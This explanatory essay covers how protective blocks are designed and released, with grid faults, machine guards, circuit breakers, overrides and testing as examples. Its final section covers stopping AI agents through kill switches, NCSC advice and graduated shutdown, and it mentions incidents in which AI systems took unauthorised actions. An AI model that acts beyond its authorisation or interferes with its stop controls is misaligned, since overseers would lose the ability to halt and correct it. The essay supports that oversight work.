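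At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a high-voltage line. Protective equipment disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, then tried to reconnect it. Automatic reconnection usually works, because most faults on overhead lines are brief, such as a lightning strike. This fault was permanent, so the attempts caused five more short circuits:

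| Fault | Seconds after the first | Duration (milliseconds) | Faults in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

The faults lasted about a third of a second in total. Each fault cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal, which is too low for computers and their cooling equipment to run. Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over instantly, and most battery systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers.

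Many sites also count disturbances. A typical scheme moves the site to backup power after three disturbances in a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it manually. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. At the third fault, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and did not return for hours.

The rule is sensible for a single data centre. Its batteries are meant to last only until a generator starts, and several disturbances in quick succession suggest that more may follow. But as with the solar inverters in the Blue Cut Fire, a safe state for one site can be a problem for the grid when many sites enter that state together. The grid coped this time, with its frequency peaking at 60.047 Hz, but operators had to bring down a voltage that had risen to 7% above normal.

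The line's retries and the data centres' counters were each reasonable, but in combination they made one broken part look like an unreliable grid. With a limit of five disturbances a minute instead of three, the counters would never have triggered, because the earliest faults were more than a minute old when the fifth occurred. Counting the first two faults as one would have delayed the transfer by only about five seconds.

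Automatic reconnection after, say, five minutes of normal voltage would have released the block sooner, but sites with the same setting would all have reconnected at once. NERC warns that large loads need to reconnect at a controlled rate. If each site waited a random time between five and 35 minutes, the 1,260 megawatts would reconnect at an average of 42 megawatts a minute.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid in the region, about 3,800 megawatts of data centres switched to backup power after a fault on another Virginian line. The loss of the first 2,970 megawatts raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 megawatts to switch. PJM rebalanced the grid within nine minutes. It describes a single fault, so counting probably does not explain the first wave. American regulators have ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for such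 loads, with the first due by the end of 2026, but PJM does not expect rules on which disturbances a data centre must tolerate until 2027.

### When people remove the block

People often disable a block that obstructs their work, which also removes its protection when it is needed. Workers bypassed about 37% of protective devices at least some of the time, according to a survey of metalworking that the federation of German accident insurers published in 2006. The figure comes from questionnaires rather than inspections of a random sample of machines, so it depends on how well the respondents knew what happened on the shop floor and how willing they were to report it. It is also 20 years old and covers one industry.

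Even so, it suggests that designers should count bypassing as part of a block's performance. A guard that would prevent 99% of injuries prevents only about 62% if workers defeat 37% of such guards. A more convenient guard that would prevent 90% still prevents about 86% if workers defeat it 5% of the time. This calculation assumes the danger is the same whether or not workers have defeated the guard. In practice, workers often defeat guards to set up a machine or clear a jam, when their hands are closest to the moving parts, so the loss of protection may be greater.

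Punishing workers for bypassing a guard does little about the reason they did it. Someone adjusting a cutting tool may need to see it move, which is impossible if the machine runs only with its guard closed. Designers can add a set-up mode that lets the machine run with its guard open, but only slowly and while the worker holds down a button. Workers might use this mode for normal production if it is fast enough. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, therefore calls for designers to consider what people would gain by defeating an interlock.

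### Automatic retry

A block that tests whether it is still needed gives people less reason to disable it. Programs that depend on another service often use a software circuit breaker, which does this with three states. Their names come from electrical circuits, so "closed" means that requests can pass:

- While the breaker is closed, it passes requests and counts failures. After too many, it opens.
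- While it is open, it rejects every request immediately, which spares users a long wait and gives the failing service a chance to recover. After a set time it becomes half-open.
- While it is half-open, it lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed it closes, and if they fail it opens again.

The main advantage of automatic release is that nobody has to be available to do it. The trial also provides new information, at little risk if a failed request does no harm. In Virginia each failed retry caused another short circuit, and in a chemical plant a failed retry might release more gas, which is one reason HSE advises against trips that reset themselves.

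A service may handle a single trial request easily and then collapse again when all its users return, so some circuit breakers increase the traffic in steps.

The time between trials also involves a trade-off between load on the service and delay after it recovers. Suppose a service fails for 32 minutes. A breaker that tries every 30 seconds makes about 64 attempts, which could add up to a heavy load if thousands of programs do the same. If the breaker starts with 30 seconds and doubles the wait after each failure, it makes only six failed attempts, but the seventh comes more than 63 minutes after the outage began, so it blocks requests for over half an hour after the service has recovered. Capping the wait at five minutes would avoid most of this delay.

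### Expiry

Where a trial would be too dangerous, a block can expire after a set time. Suppose a danger has an 80% chance of being present, and this chance halves every hour. Lifting the block too early causes a loss of 100, and each unnecessary hour of blocking causes a loss of 5. Waiting another hour is worthwhile until the chance falls below about 9%, so the block should last four hours. If lifting it too early causes a loss of 1,000, the best duration is still only seven hours.

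Expiry guarantees that a forgotten block will end, even if the person who set it has left the company. But it is suitable only when the danger passes on its own. A jammed valve, for example, will still be jammed when the block expires. An attacker who knows the expiry time can also wait for it.

The designer must also choose what happens when a block expires. When a bank's hold on a suspicious payment runs out, the bank can send the money or return it to the customer's account. Sending it favours honest customers in a hurry, while returning it gives better protection against fraud. As with an unanswered approval request, the better default depends on which mistake is easier to undo.

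Expiry can also apply to a bypass. If technicians disable a trip for repairs, a timer can restore it at the end of their shift in case they forget. But the trip may then shut down the plant while they are still working on its sensor, so a warning before the timer runs out is useful.

### Emergency override

An override lets a person lift a block in cases the designers did not foresee, which is why the Warsaw investigators wanted one for the A320's spoilers and reversers. Similarly, in some hospitals a doctor who normally has no access to a patient's file can open it in an emergency by giving a reason, and the software records the access for later review.

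The decision threshold shows how freely people should be able to use an override. If wrongly opening a file counts as a loss of 50 and missing a dangerous allergy counts as a loss of 1,000, the override is worthwhile when at least about 5% of its uses are necessary.

Reviewing override records lets an organisation estimate how often people use the override correctly. If they use it every day, either the block is badly designed or they are abusing the override, and the reasons they gave may show which. The records may also deter misuse, but only if someone reads them, and they cannot undo harm already done.

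An override needs its own power source and a person who knows how to use it. The Fukushima operators had permission to open the valves but lacked the electricity to do so.

### Reduced operation

Often a system can do part of its job instead of stopping. If a railway signal fails at "stop", a signaller can authorise the driver to pass it slowly enough to stop within the distance the driver can see. If the train brakes at 0.7 m/s² and the driver can see 100 m ahead, it could travel at about 12 m/s (43 km/h). In fog, if the driver can see only 25 m, it could travel at only half that speed.

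Reduced operation limits the disruption from a false alarm and keeps the system useful while someone investigates. It also makes people less tempted to bypass the block. But it replaces a strong protection with a weaker one, such as a driver's eyesight, just when something has gone wrong. It may also let people put off a repair, because a slow railway causes fewer complaints than a closed one.

The reduced mode must also be safe for the particular fault. A car with an overheating engine can usually drive slowly to a garage, but a car with failing brakes should not move at all. If the system cannot identify the fault, a full stop may be the only safe choice, provided that stopping is safe.

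### Testing the release

Engineers usually test whether a block operates, but a release can also fail unnoticed. If a release mechanism fails at random once in 100,000 hours and is tested once a year, the formula for hidden faults gives an average chance of about 4.4% that it will not work when needed. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

Each test takes time and can introduce faults. If one test in 1,000 leaves the mechanism out of order until the next test, the chance of failure cannot fall below 0.1%, however often engineers test. A test that briefly removes a protection also exposes the plant, so it is usually best done while the plant is shut down.

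A realistic test removes whatever would be missing in an emergency. Opening a valve from a fully powered control room proves that the motor works, but not that anyone could open the valve during a blackout. Practising with the power off would show how long it takes to find and connect a portable battery. This is expensive and can't cover every emergency, but it also trains the people needed for the release.

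### Stopping an AI agent

Interruptibility is the most important property for AI agents. People should be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent and reverse what it has done, and the agent should be unable to interfere with these controls. The stop mechanism must therefore be separate from the agent's reasoning. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running kill switches on a separate control system that the agent cannot alter.

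Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The journalist Graham Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes its advice that operators should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent immediately. To do this, operators may need to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the AI model that makes its decisions, as well as end its program.

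The NCSC also warns against relying on written instructions alone. During a long task, software may shorten the record of earlier messages to save space. An instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" can be lost in the process, which releases the block by accident. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions and backing them with technical controls.

The NCSC recommends giving the passwords and digital keys an agent uses the shortest workable lifetime. If operators lose contact with the agent, its access then ends without anyone having to act. However, a legitimate task may stop halfway when a key expires.

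An abrupt stop can do damage. If someone stops an agent while it is moving a customer's records to a new database, it might have deleted 200 old records and written only 150 new ones. Some developers therefore group actions so that they can reverse each group as a whole, though no software can recall an email that somebody has already read. Halting the agent doesn't undo its effects, so whoever controls the systems the agent works in has to be ready to repair the damage.

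Researchers at IBM propose a graduated response that first limits how often the agent can use its tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and finally triggers an irreversible kill switch. The early steps make a false alarm less disruptive, but they give a fast agent more time to do harm, and each added step can itself fail. A permanent stop makes sense if an attacker may have taken over the agent, since restarting it could put the attacker back in control, and operators can start a clean copy instead.

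Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that earlier NCSC guidance tells organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access and who can stop it. They should also decide who can restart it, and make sure those people are reachable. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are available to watch, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. If a false alarm at 2 am stops an agent that assigns ambulances, somebody on duty must be able to restart it or take over its work.
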